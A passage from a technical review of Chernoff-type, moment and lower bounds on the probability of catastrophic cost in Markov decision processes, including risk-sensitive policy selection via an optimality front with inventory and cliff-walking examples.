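The breakdown point is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105. With L = 100, the tilted mean equals the catastrophe level when 0.9·exp(θ) = 100/101, which gives θ ≈ 0.095. At this θ, M(θ) is 10.1 and the bound is 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, while the true probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The tilted agent continues with probability 100/101 instead of 0.9, so its catastrophes come from runs that continue for too long.

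The useful range of θ is narrow. The bound is 0.013 at θ = 0.05, falls to 0.00085 at 0.1, rises to 0.0076 at 0.105, and is infinite at 0.106.

Software can miss the breakdown if it solves the linear equations V = b + BV instead of summing the series, because those equations usually have a solution beyond the breakdown point as well. For this agent, whose final step has zero cost, the equation is V = 0.1 + 0.9·exp(θ)V. At θ = 0.2 its solution is −1.01, which is impossible for an average of exponentials. A program should therefore check the spectral radius before using the solution. Simulation can also miss the breakdown, since the average of a finite number of runs is always finite. When Moharrami and colleagues estimate a related exponential average from simulated runs, they cap the exponentials to make their algorithm converge. Such a cap lowers the average, so an upper bound computed from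 it is no longer guaranteed to hold.

Control theorists call a related phenomenon neurotic breakdown, a term that goes back to Peter Whittle. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses the term when the best achievable risk-adjusted cost is finite for one value of the risk parameter θ and infinite for a larger one. At the larger value, every controller has infinite risk-adjusted cost, so the criterion cannot rank them. Breakdown of a single policy is a weaker condition, since another policy may still have a finite value at the same θ.

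In control problems, M(θ) can become infinite even over a single step, because costs are often quadratic and disturbances are often normally distributed. If the cost is X² and X is a standard normal variable, M(θ) equals 1/√(1 − 2θ) for θ < 1/2 and is infinite for θ ≥ 1/2. *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) therefore stresses the need to establish the safe range of θ first.

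### Heavy-tailed costs

For some costs, M(θ) is infinite at every positive θ. Suppose the probability that the cost is at least x equals 1/x³ for every x above 1. The exponential of θx eventually outgrows any power of x, however small θ is, so M(θ) is infinite and there is no exponential bound. This cost has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, and its probability of reaching 100 is one in a million. Cantelli's inequality, which requires only the mean and variance, still bounds that probability by about 0.00008.

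A finite Markov chain with bounded step costs and certain termination cannot have a heavy-tailed total cost, because the probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length. Heavy tails can arise when the cost of a single step has no upper limit, as with earthquake damage, or when the chain has infinitely many states.

If costs are non-negative, replacing every step cost above L with L makes M(θ) finite when run length is bounded. The exceedance probability stays the same, because a run with such a step is a catastrophe before and after the change, and all other runs keep their cost. In the one-step example, the bound for the capped cost tends to the true probability of one in a million as θ grows. Costly loops can still produce a breakdown point after capping.

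### Discounted costs

Many models of endless processes discount future costs by multiplying the cost at step i, counting from zero, by βⁱ, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If no step costs more than c_max, the discounted total is at most K = c_max/(1 − β), so its exponential moment is always finite and there is no breakdown point.

Discounting does complicate the recursion. After the first step, the remaining cost is β times a discounted total that starts afresh, and θ times that product is the same as θβ times the fresh total. So

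V(s;θ) = exp(θc(s,a)) Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′;θβ).

The value at θ depends on values at θβ, which depend on values at θβ², and so on. Because the parameter shrinks with each step, the agent in effect becomes less averse to risk over time, and its best action in a given state may change. *RASR* (2022) uses the same shrinking parameter for rewards.

Suppose an agent must choose at every step between a certain cost of 1.2 and a gamble that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its choice does not affect later steps. With θ = 1 and β = 0.5, the entropic risk of the gamble is 1.43 at the first step, 1.24 at the second and 1.12 at the third. The agent should therefore choose the certain cost at the first two steps and the gamble from then on. If it replanned at the third step with θ = 1, it would choose the certain cost at that step, contrary to its original plan.

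In this example the policy changes once and then stays the same. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, prove that every model with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that stops changing after finitely many steps. For each discount factor, a single unchanging policy is optimal throughout a range of θ near zero, and the shrinking parameter eventually enters that range. With infinitely many states, the policy may never stop changing. The finite-state result goes back to Jaquette, but Bäuerle and colleagues found parts of the original proof impossible to reconstruct and one inequality in it false, so they wrote a new one.

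A computer cannot follow the parameter all the way to zero, so it needs a rule for stopping. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, start from the worst case, in which every remaining step costs c_max, and apply the recursion N times. The error in the optimal exponential moment is then less than

exp(θK)(exp(θβᴺK) − 1).

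For a tolerance ε, it is enough to take N as the smallest whole number at or above

log_β( log(1 + ε·exp(−θK))/(θK) ).

With θ = 1, β = 0.9 and c_max = 1, a tolerance of ε = 0.01 requires N = 161 steps, and each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 22 steps. The policy's value stays within ε of the optimum whatever the agent does after step N. Because the calculation starts from the worst case, the computed value is never below the true value of the policy it produces. The computed value therefore gives a valid upper bound on the probability of catastrophic cost even if the calculation stops early.

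The rule is conservative. An intermediate line of the proof shows that the computed value is at most exp(θβᴺK) times the optimum. If a relative error of one per cent is acceptable, 66 steps are enough here. Relative error is the relevant measure because the exponential bound is proportional to M(θ).

Zhang and colleagues minimise the expected exponential of θ times cost, with θ positive, and call this case risk-seeking. But under the usual convention, which *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012) follows, a positive parameter on costs means risk aversion. The stopping rule above is the one Zhang and colleagues give for positive θ.

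An alternative is to apply the entropic risk at every step with the same θ. According to *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), some stationary policy is then optimal, but the criterion is no longer the entropic risk of the total cost. For costs, the value of this criterion is never below the entropic risk of the total, because entropic risk rises with θ and the exact recursion uses smaller parameters at later steps. Replacing ρ(θ) with this value therefore keeps the bound valid, though it may be looser.

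Whether a catastrophe occurs rarely depends on the discounted total cost. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, a cost of 10 at step 50 adds only about 0.05 to that total. When costs are non-negative, the discounted total never exceeds the undiscounted one, so a bound on the probability that the discounted total exceeds a threshold may be too low for the undiscounted total.

Discounting also cannot replace a random end to the run. If an agent incurs a cost of 0.2 at every step, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a total of 2. If the agent instead has a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each step, the average total is also 2, but the total reaches 10 with probability 0.006, and the exponential moment is infinite once θ reaches about 0.53. Su and colleagues use this pair of models, with rewards in place of costs, to argue for undiscounted totals. They prove that if the run eventually ends under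 every policy and the optimal value is finite, the undiscounted problem has an optimal policy that does not change over time. Their policy-iteration method, which repeatedly improves a policy, must start from one with a finite value, and they know of no practical way to find one.

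## How loose the bound is

The best exponential bound for the 100-step agent is 5.3 × 10⁻⁷, about seven times its true probability of catastrophe, 7.6 × 10⁻⁸. For an agent that faces one rare and very large loss, the best bound can be hundreds of thousands of times the true probability. The same two errors make the bound too large in both cases.

### Two sources of slack

Multiplying M(θ) by exp(−θL) gives E[exp(θ(C − L))], so a run with cost C counts as exp(θ(C − L)) in the bound. In the exceedance probability, a run counts as 1 if it reaches L and as 0 if it does not. The difference is

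M(θ)exp(−θL) − P(C ≥ L) = E[exp(θ(C − L)); C < L] + E[exp(θ(C − L)) − 1; C ≥ L],

where runs that fail the condition after the semicolon contribute zero to the average. Call the first average the shortfall weight, since it comes from runs that stay below L. Call the other the overshoot excess, since it comes from runs that go beyond L.

Raising θ reduces the shortfall weight and increases the overshoot excess, as the 100-step agent shows.

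| θ | Exponential bound | Shortfall weight | Overshoot excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| log 11 ≈ 2.40 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

At θ = 1, the bound counts a run that costs 5 as 0.0067 of a catastrophe, but such runs are about 38,000 times as common as catastrophes. At θ = 3, it counts a run that costs 15 as more than three million catastrophes. At the best θ, a small increase would add as much to the overcounting of runs above the catastrophe threshold as it would remove from the weight of runs below it.

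If no run can cost more than L, there is no overshoot excess, and the shortfall weight vanishes as θ grows. The bound for the robot's main road therefore tends to the true probability. The shifted bound has the same two kinds of error, but runs with zero cost add nothing to it, which matters a great deal when they are the majority.

### Many small costs

The tilted distribution shows how the slack grows with the length of the run. Undoing the reweighting gives an exact formula for the exceedance probability:

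P(C ≥ L) = M(θ)exp(−θL) · E_θ[exp(−θ(C − L)); C ≥ L].

The average on the right is the true probability divided by the bound. At the best θ, the mean cost under the tilted distribution is L. If the run consists of many independent steps, the tilted cost is roughly normal, so about half of the tilted runs fall below L and contribute nothing. Among the rest, only runs with costs within a few multiples of 1/θ of L contribute much. The spread of the tilted cost grows with the square root of the number of steps n, so the fraction of tilted runs in that range shrinks like 1/√n.

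For whole-number costs, this argument leads to a formula. Let v be the variance of the total cost under the tilted distribution. Each total just above L then has a tilted probability of about 1/√(2πv), and the factors 1, exp(−θ), exp(−2θ), … add up to 1/(1 − exp(−θ)). Therefore

P(C ≥ L) ≈ (Chernoff bound) / (√(2πv) · (1 − exp(−θ))).

This is the Bahadur–Rao theorem for whole-number costs. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) proves it by a similar argument, and *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities* (2012) gives a relative error of order 1/n. L must be a total that the agent can reach.

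For the 100-step agent, v is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 and exp(−θ) is 1/11, so the divisor is 6.84. The corrected estimate is 7.8 × 10⁻⁸, two per cent above the true value.

If the run length and the catastrophe level both increase tenfold, to 1,000 steps and L = 100, the Chernoff bound is about 22 times too large. At 10,000 steps and L = 1,000, it is about 68 times too large. The exponent nevertheless becomes more accurate, as Cramér's theorem implies. The logarithm of the bound is 88 per cent of the logarithm of the true probability at 100 steps, and 98 per cent at 1,000 steps.

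Overestimating the probability by a factor of seven makes little difference to a certifier here. Raising L from 10 to 11 lowers the Chernoff bound to 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is below the true probability of reaching 10. In general, if the bound is too large by a factor F, raising L by about log(F)/θ brings it down to the true probability of reaching the original L. For this agent, that increase is 0.8 units of cost.

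### The corrected figure is only an estimate

A relative error of order 1/n is at most some constant divided by n in long runs, but the theorem does not give the constant. The corrected figure may therefore lie below the true probability, so a certifier cannot use it as an upper bound without further proof. Dang, McKelvie and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Pearson's chi-squared test* that most results that reverse the Chernoff bound have the same limitation, because these results describe the limit of infinitely many samples but not how fast it is approached. The Bahadur–Rao theorem also keeps the catastrophe level per step fixed as n grows, whereas *Sharp large deviation results for sums of independent random variables* (2012) gives expansions that hold uniformly over levels.

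Using the wrong version of the formula is a more immediate danger. *Sample-path Large Deviations in Credit Risk* (2009) states the theorem in two versions, one for costs on an evenly spaced grid, such as whole numbers, and one for costs that don't fit any such grid. The second has θ where the first has 1 − exp(−θ). For the 100-step agent, the second version gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, less than half the true probability.

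The corrected estimate is also less accurate when steps with small costs can, rarely, have a large one. Suppose each of the 100 steps also has a one-in-a-billion chance of costing 10. The true probability of catastrophe rises from 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The Chernoff bound rises much more, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the corrected estimate is 7.9 × 10⁻⁷, more than four times the true probability. The tilted cost is no longer close to normal, because a tilted run usually contains zero, one or two large costs.

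In *Nearly Tight Universal Bounds for the Binomial Tail Probabilities*, Zhu, Li and Hayashi (2022) prove upper and lower bounds for independent steps that each cost 1 with the same probability and 0 otherwise. The two bounds never differ by more than a factor of 89/44, or about 2.02. For the 100-step agent, the lower bound is 7.631 × 10⁻⁸ and the upper bound is 7.638 × 10⁻⁸. Their results also imply that the corrected figure is always an upper bound for such agents, so 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ is safe to report here. For bounded independent variables in general, Hoeffding published widely used inequalities in 1963. According to *On Hoeffding's Inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved them until Talagrand inserted missing factors in 1995.

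### Markov chains

When steps depend on one another, some of the slack can come from how the bound is calculated. The theorem of Moulos and Anantharam from the previous section has a constant multiplier K. In earlier bounds with the correct exponent, the multiplier grew with the length of the run or depended on the threshold.

For a fixed threshold above the long-run average cost, the true probability has an additional factor of order 1/√n, as it does for independent steps. Moulos and Anantharam show that no bound with a multiplier independent of the threshold can include such a factor. When the threshold equals the long-run average cost, the exponent is zero and the true probability tends to one half, so a multiplier that shrank towards zero would eventually make the bound false.

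The constant K can make the bound much looser. In a variant of the 100-step agent, a step costs 1 with probability 0.01 after a cost-free step and 0.1 after a costly one, and the run begins as if after a cost-free step. The true probability that the total cost reaches 10 is about 7.9 × 10⁻⁶. If every transition is possible, K is at most the largest ratio between the probabilities of entering the same state from two different states, which here is 0.1/0.01 = 10. The theorem's bound is 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than ninety times the true probability.

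The backward recursion computes M(θ) for the actual length of the run, so it needs no such constant. The resulting Chernoff bound is 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, nine times the true probability. The eigenvalue is still convenient for very long runs, because one calculation works for every n. Moulos and Anantharam also prove, under slightly stronger conditions, that (log M(θ))/n is within log(K)/n of the logarithm of the eigenvalue for every θ.

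### One rare, very large loss

If an agent's cost is 100 with probability 10⁻⁶ and 0 otherwise, the probability that the cost exceeds L = 10 is also 10⁻⁶. The Chernoff bound is smallest at θ ≈ 0.116, where it is 0.35, about 350,000 times the true probability.

Of this 0.35, the shortfall weight is 0.31 and the overshoot excess is 0.035. Most of the bound thus comes from runs in which nothing happens, although the underlying cause is the size of the loss. The minimising θ has to be small, because otherwise the loss would dominate M(θ), and at a small θ each harmless run still counts as almost a third of a catastrophe.

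For a loss of size s above L with probability p, the Chernoff bound works out as

(p/r)^r · ((1 − p)/(1 − r))^(1 − r), with r = L/s.

The bound falls only like p^(L/s) as the loss becomes rarer. Reducing the probability of the loss of 100 from one in a million to one in a billion would only halve the bound, to 0.17.

The shifted bound is much better here because the harmless runs cost exactly zero. Its value is

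p(exp(θs) − 1)/(exp(θL) − 1),

which decreases as θ falls and tends to ps/L. For s = 100 this limit is 10⁻⁵, ten times the truth, and all of the remaining slack is overshoot excess. The table shows both bounds for losses of different sizes, each with probability one in a million and L = 10.

| Size of the loss | Best exponential bound | Best shifted bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
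| 20 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.000005 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.0001 |

The true probability is the same in every row. An engineer who assigns a catastrophe an enormous cost to stress its importance therefore makes the bound on its probability looser.

### Charging a catastrophe only L

In the first row of the table, the loss is exactly L and both bounds equal the true probability. This suggests tightening the bounds by setting the catastrophe's cost to 10 instead of 100. As the previous section explained, when costs are non-negative, lowering a step cost from above L to L does not change which runs count as catastrophes.

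The repair is complete if the catastrophe ends the run and no cost has accumulated before it. If costs can follow the catastrophe, the model can be changed so that any step costing L or more leads straight to the end state. The run already counts as a catastrophe, so later costs don't change the exceedance probability.

Costs that come before the catastrophe are harder to remove. Suppose the 100-step agent also faces a one-in-a-million terminal loss, so that its true probability of catastrophe is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. If the loss occurs at the start and costs 10, the Chernoff bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. If it occurs after the last step, the 10 is added to the costs the agent has already incurred, and the bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. This is much lower than the bound of 0.39 for a final loss of 100, but it is still 34 times the true probability.

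A certifier can avoid the problem by treating the terminal loss separately:

P(C ≥ L) ≤ P(terminal loss) + E[exp(θ(C − L)); no terminal loss].

An ordinary backward recursion gives the exact probability of the loss. The exponential recursion gives the other term if the loss state has the value 0, which removes runs with the loss from the average. For the 100-step agent, the two terms add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, regardless of when the loss occurs or how large it is.

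Capping the cost of each step does not help when the overshoot comes from many moderate costs. For example, ten steps that cost 5 each are all below L = 10, but their total is 50. Capping the total requires the model to track the cost accumulated so far. A program can then compute the exceedance probability exactly, so the bound is unnecessary.

### Moment bounds

For non-negative costs, Markov's inequality also applies to powers of the cost. For any k > 0,

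P(C ≥ L) ≤ E[Cᵏ]/Lᵏ.

A run now counts as (C/L)ᵏ instead of exp(θ(C − L)). Set k = θL. Since log x never exceeds x − 1,

(C/L)ᵏ = exp(θL · log(C/L)) ≤ exp(θL(C/L − 1)) = exp(θ(C − L)).

The moment bound of order θL gives each run no more weight than the exponential bound at θ does, whether the run's cost falls below L or above it. Both the shortfall weight and the overshoot excess shrink, so the moment bound is at least as tight.

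The order θL is usually a fraction, but the best whole-number order is also never worse than the best θ. Freedman (2019), in *Operational Interpretations of the Chernoff Inequality*, credits Philips and Nelson (1995) with the first proof that the moment bound is tighter. *moment v chernoff* (2018) works through a short argument for whole-number orders. Let B be the smallest value of E[Cᵏ]/Lᵏ over k = 0, 1, 2, …, so that E[Cᵏ] is at least B·Lᵏ for every k. Multiply both sides by θᵏ/k! and add them up. The left side becomes M(θ) and the right side B·exp(θL), so

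B ≤ M(θ)exp(−θL).

Starting the sums at k = 1 shows that the bound from the best moment of order 1 or more is also never worse than the shifted bound. Freedman extends the result from the exponential to any function whose value and derivatives are all positive.

For the 100-step agent, the best whole-number order for the moment bound is 24, close to θL = 23.98. The resulting bound is 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, about four times the true probability, and both kinds of slack are roughly half as large as in the Chernoff bound. For the rare loss of 100, the moment bound of order k is 10⁻⁶ × 10ᵏ. The first moment gives 10⁻⁵, the same as the limit of the shifted bound. With fractional orders, the bound approaches the true probability of 10⁻⁶ as k approaches zero.

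Moments can also be finite when M(θ) is infinite. For example, the heavy-tailed cost from the previous section reaches x with probability 1/x³, so it reaches 100 with probability 10⁻⁶. The moment of order 2.78 gives an upper bound of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ on that probability, about half the bound from Cantelli's inequality.

For a fixed policy in a decision process, whole-number moments have a backward recursion. Write m_k(s) for the expected kth power of the cost still to come in state s. Expanding (c + R)ᵏ gives

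m_k(s) = Σ_j (k choose j) c(s,a)^(k−j) Σ P(s′|s,a) m_j(s′),

where j runs from 0 to k. A program therefore has to carry all the lower moments along with the one it wants. Fractional powers do not expand into finitely many moments, so they have no recursion of this kind. The order needed also grows with the problem: for 1,000 steps and L = 100, it is about 240.

### Lower bounds

Since a large upper bound does not show that catastrophe is likely, a certifier may also want a lower bound. For n independent 0-or-1 costs with equal probabilities, dividing the Chernoff bound by n + 1 gives a simple lower bound, one of the known reverse Chernoff bounds that Zhu and colleagues list. For the 100-step agent, it is 5.3 × 10⁻⁹. Another bound on their list gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is quite close to the true probability.

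Theodosopoulos (2005), in *A Reversion of the Chernoff Bound*, constructs a lower bound for general positive variables that uses only the exponential moment. The idea is to choose a tilt θ₁ under which most runs cost between L and some higher level U. Inside this window exp(θ₁C) is at most exp(θ₁U), so the window's probability is at least exp(−θ₁U) times its share of M(θ₁). The runs outside the window must not take up all of M(θ₁), and exponential bounds at a lower tilt θ₀ and a higher tilt θ₂ limit what they contribute. The result is

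P(C ≥ L) ≥ exp(−θ₁U) · (M(θ₁) − M(θ₀)exp((θ₁ − θ₀)L) − M(θ₂)exp(−(θ₂ − θ₁)U)).

Any choice with 0 ≤ θ₀ < θ₁ < θ₂ and U > L gives a valid lower bound, though a poor choice makes it negative. Theodosopoulos proves that some choice gives a positive bound if L is above the average cost.

For the 100-step agent, the best choice gives a lower bound of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, eleven orders of magnitude below the Chernoff upper bound. The tilted cost has a standard deviation of more than 3, so the window must extend well above L, to about 18.5. Each additional unit of width multiplies the lower bound by a further factor of about 1/15, before counting the extra probability that the wider window captures.

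An older version, which Theodosopoulos attributes to Stroock, uses Chebyshev's inequality, with the variance of the tilted cost, to limit the runs outside the window. Theodosopoulos argues that his bound is tighter far enough into the tail. For the 100-step agent, the older version gives a better bound, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but it is still of little practical use.

The rare loss of 100 gives the opposite result. Every catastrophe costs exactly 100, so the window around 100 can be narrow, and the lower bound can be made arbitrarily close to 10⁻⁶. With the shifted bound as the upper limit, the certifier learns that the probability lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The lower bound from the section on Markov's inequality, which requires knowing the largest possible cost, also approaches 10⁻⁶ as θ grows.

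These calculations assume exact values of M(θ). Ostrovsky and Sirota (2017), in *Inversion of Tchebychev-Tchernov inequality*, study what can be inferred about the tail from estimates of M(θ) alone. A lower estimate gives a lower bound on the tail probability under extra conditions, including that the negative logarithm of the tail probability is convex in the cost. With both upper and lower estimates, weaker conditions suffice. For example, if M(θ) lies between exp((1 − δ²)θ²/2) and exp(θ²/2) for every θ, then the tail probability at x is at least exp(−(1 + cδ)x²/2) for some constant c. They conjecture that δ² can replace δ in this result. The result describes the shape of the tail, but a certifier cannot calculate a numerical bound from it because they do not compute c.

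### What the tighter answers cost to compute

The table compares the methods for a fixed policy with whole-number costs.

| Method | 100-step agent | Rare loss of 100 | Work in a decision process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoff bound | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.35 | one backward pass for each θ |
| Best shifted bound | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | one backward pass for each θ |
| Best whole-number moment bound | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | k moments per state for order k |
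| Theodosopoulos's lower bound | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | three backward passes for each choice of tilts |
| Exact probability | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | L probabilities per state |

The exact method stores, for each state and each whole number b up to L, the probability that the remaining cost is at least b. With L = 10 that is ten numbers per state, fewer than the 24 moments the best moment bound requires. Moment bounds are worth using only when L is large compared with the unit of cost. If a company measures costs in cents and a catastrophe is a loss of 100,000 dollars, the exact method needs ten million numbers per state. The moment bound does not depend on the unit, so the order it needs stays the same.

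The corrected estimate needs the tilted variance, which a program can compute by differentiating the backward recursion twice. This takes about three times as much computation as M(θ) alone. For the agent whose costly steps make further costly steps more likely, the estimate is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, close to the true value.

Finding a policy that minimises a higher moment is harder than computing that moment for a fixed policy, because the best action can depend on the cost already accumulated, as it can when minimising the exact probability.

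## Choosing a policy by the bound instead of the probability

When the agent's policy is still open, the exponential bound has an advantage over the tighter methods: at any given θ, one backward pass finds the policy that minimises it. Write P_π and M_π(θ) for the probability and the exponential moment under a policy π. The exponential bound holds for every policy and every positive θ, so

min_π P_π(C ≥ L) ≤ min_π min_θ M_π(θ)exp(−θL).

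The order of the two minimisations on the right makes no difference. With θ on the outside, the right-hand side is

min_θ [ exp(−θL) · min_π M_π(θ) ].

The inner minimum is the ordinary exponential-utility problem, so only a search over one number remains. Marthe and colleagues propose minimizing the bound instead of the exact probability, which is computationally hard to minimize.

### Why the chosen policy ignores past costs

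The double minimisation yields a policy that minimises the exponential moment at some θ. This policy can be deterministic, because randomising between two actions averages their scores, and the average cannot be below the smaller score. It also ignores the cost already incurred, because that cost multiplies every action's score by the same factor. It uses only the current state and the number of steps left. Marthe and colleagues credit this result to Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023).

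The policy with the lowest exceedance probability may need to remember past costs. The robot spoils a quarter of the samples under its best policy, which chooses the road based on the length of the first leg, and half under any memoryless policy.

Even if the search included this policy, the double minimisation would choose the main road. The policy's trips last 4 hours with probability 3/4 and 9 hours with probability 1/4, so its exponential bound is 0.75·exp(−2θ) + 0.25·exp(3θ), whose minimum is about 0.95. The bound for the main road tends to 0.5 as θ grows. The policy is better than the main road, but its bound is larger because the exponential gives the occasional 9-hour trip a large weight.

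### Searching over θ

For a single policy, the logarithm of the bound is a convex function of θ, so bisection finds its minimum. When the agent can choose among policies, the function to minimise is the pointwise minimum of many convex functions. It can have several local minima, so bisection may stop at a local minimum that is not the global one.

One remedy is to try a grid of values. Marthe and colleagues prove a guarantee for a catastrophe level of zero, which is no restriction because one can always subtract L from the total cost. Suppose that C − L always lies between −D and D, and that under every policy it is at least b with probability at least p, for some positive b and p. Then it is enough to search from 0 up to

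θ_max = log(1/p)/b

in steps of 2·log(1 + ε)/D. The best bound on the grid is at most 1 + ε times the best bound over all θ.

The grid can stop at θ_max because, for any larger θ, the overshooting runs alone contribute at least p·exp(θb) ≥ 1, which makes the bound useless. The step size is small enough because changing θ by t changes the bound by at most a factor of exp(tD), and every θ in the range is within half a step of a grid point.

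The published proposition has a sign error in the search limit. It uses rewards and a negative parameter β, and gives the lowest β as ln(p)/a, where a is negative. Since p is below 1, that number is positive. The proof uses ln(1/p)/a instead, which has the right sign and corresponds to θ_max above.

The grid may need to be very fine. If costs range from 0 to 100 and L = 10, then D = 90, and an accuracy of one per cent requires, in the worst case, about 4,500 backward passes per unit of θ. For the 100-step agent, a grid about 400 times coarser would still come within one per cent of the Chernoff bound.

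The guarantee also applies only to the value of the bound, so a policy whose bound is within one per cent of the smallest may still have an exceedance probability many times the lowest achievable.

### The policies that are optimal for some θ

Neighbouring grid points usually give the same policy, so most of the computation on a grid is wasted. Marthe and colleagues avoid this by finding the values of θ at which the best policy changes.

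In a process with finitely many states, actions and steps, the best policy changes only a finite number of times as θ rises from zero, and then stays the same. This is because each policy's exponential moment is a finite sum of exponentials in θ. The difference between two such sums is either zero everywhere or zero at no more than n − 1 values of θ, where n is the number of possible total costs. Marthe and colleagues call the list of best policies, with the range of θ for each, the optimality front.

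Their theoretical limit on the length of this list is extremely large, but the lists in their experiments are short. In random single-decision problems, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 50 raised the average number of changes only from 1.25 to 2.36.

The algorithm finds where the best action changes by using the gap between the best action and the runner-up. Suppose at some θ the best action's entropic risk is lower than any other's by at least Δ, and the largest and smallest possible costs differ by R. If θ increases by t, the logarithm of each action's exponential moment increases by at least t times the smallest cost and at most t times the largest. No other action can overtake the best one until tR reaches θΔ, so the algorithm can increase θ by θΔ/R without missing a change.

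The jumps shrink as θ approaches a change, so the algorithm also has a minimum step, which means it could miss a policy that is optimal only on a very short range of θ. In one test, the preferred action changed at θ = log 49, or about 3.9. The algorithm located the change to within 0.01 using 22 values of θ, while an even grid over the same range would have used 800.

The full procedure, DOLFIN, applies this search at every state, working backwards from the last step. For each state and each range of θ, it stores the distribution of the remaining cost under the best policy. It then moves one step earlier and splits a range wherever the best action changes within it.

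Once the list is complete, we can choose the policy with the smallest bound, or compute each policy's actual exceedance probability and choose the policy with the lowest. The second choice never has a higher exceedance probability than the first, because the policy with the smallest bound is also on the list.

The second choice brings back some of the work that the bound was meant to avoid, because an exact probability requires the distribution of the total cost. In a small problem, computing that distribution for 20 policies can take as much work as finding the true optimum. The list is more useful when there are too many possible totals for either calculation, because an engineer can simulate the policies on it instead. This answers the objection that nobody knows which policies to simulate. The policies are also easier to carry out, because the agent does not have to keep track of its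 past costs.

### Inventory and Cliff

In Marthe and colleagues' main test, a store has room for 10 items, and the policy sets how many to order at each of 10 steps. Demand at each step is distributed like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. Each sale brings in 4, each item in stock costs 1, and an order costs 3 plus 2 per item. A run fails if the total profit is at most a given fraction of the best achievable average profit. The cost C is minus the total profit, and L is minus this profit threshold.

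The optimality front contained 20 policies. The table gives the actual probability of failure for each chosen policy, not the bound on it, which would be larger.

| Threshold, as a fraction of the best mean | Policy with the smallest bound | Best policy on the front | Risk-neutral policy | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.29 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.33 | 1.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.24 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.22 × 10⁻⁶ |
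| 0.5 | 3.28 × 10⁻³ | 3.26 × 10⁻³ | 5.73 × 10⁻³ | 7.85 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.66 | 0.0391 | 0.0391 | 0.0462 | 0.0165 |
| 0.75 | 0.0878 | 0.0878 | 0.0977 | 0.0447 |

At the lowest threshold, minimising the bound makes failure almost five times rarer than maximising average profit. Choosing the policy on the front with the lowest actual failure probability nearly halves the failure rate again. But the true optimum, which uses the profit so far, fails 20 times less often than that policy. This factor falls to about 4 when the threshold is half the best mean profit, and to 2 when it is three quarters. Profits vary widely from step to step in this problem, so two runs with the same stock can be at very different distances from the threshold, and the best order depends on that distance.

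Marthe and colleagues also tested a recursion that applies the threshold probability afresh at each step. It did worse than the risk-neutral policy at every threshold, and its policy always failed when the threshold was at least half the best mean.

The other test, Cliff, is a grid on which an agent has 15 steps to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Some of its moves go in a random direction. The agent gets −0.5 for falling and between 0.5 and 1 for reaching the goal, with a higher reward for arriving earlier. Nothing accumulates along the way, so the agent's position contains all the information it needs and, as expected, the best policy on the front matches the true optimum. When the event to avoid is falling, that policy has a 3.72 per cent chance of it, compared with 4.50 per cent for the risk-neutral policy. When the event is not reaching the goal, the chances are 4.65 and 4.84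 per cent.

However, the results for Cliff contain an error. For the policy with the smallest bound, the paper reports a 3.38 per cent chance of falling, which is lower than the supposed optimum. It also gives the chance of a random move as 0.3 in one place and 0.1 in another. The inventory results are therefore better evidence for the method.

### Rare large losses against common small ones

The bound can also rank two policies in the wrong order when neither needs memory. Let L = 10. Policy A costs 100 with probability 10⁻⁶, policy B costs 10 with probability 10⁻⁴, and both otherwise cost nothing.

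| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Average cost | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Chernoff bound | 0.35 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Best shifted bound | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |

Minimizing the Chernoff bound selects B, although B causes a catastrophe a hundred times as often as A, because A's overshoot inflates A's bound. Minimizing the shifted bound selects A instead.

Switching to the shifted bound requires no new search for policies. At a fixed θ, the shifted bound increases with M(θ), so the same policy minimises both bounds, and only the choice of θ changes. In this example, A has the lower exponential moment when θ is below about 0.039, and B has the lower one above that value, so both policies are on the optimality front. A is also the better choice when the policies are compared by their true probabilities.

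These remedies would fail if A's loss were 1,000 or more, because B would then have the lower exponential moment at every positive θ. A would drop off the front, and minimizing the shifted bound would no longer select it. Counting a catastrophe as a loss of only L, as the previous section described, would restore the correct order.

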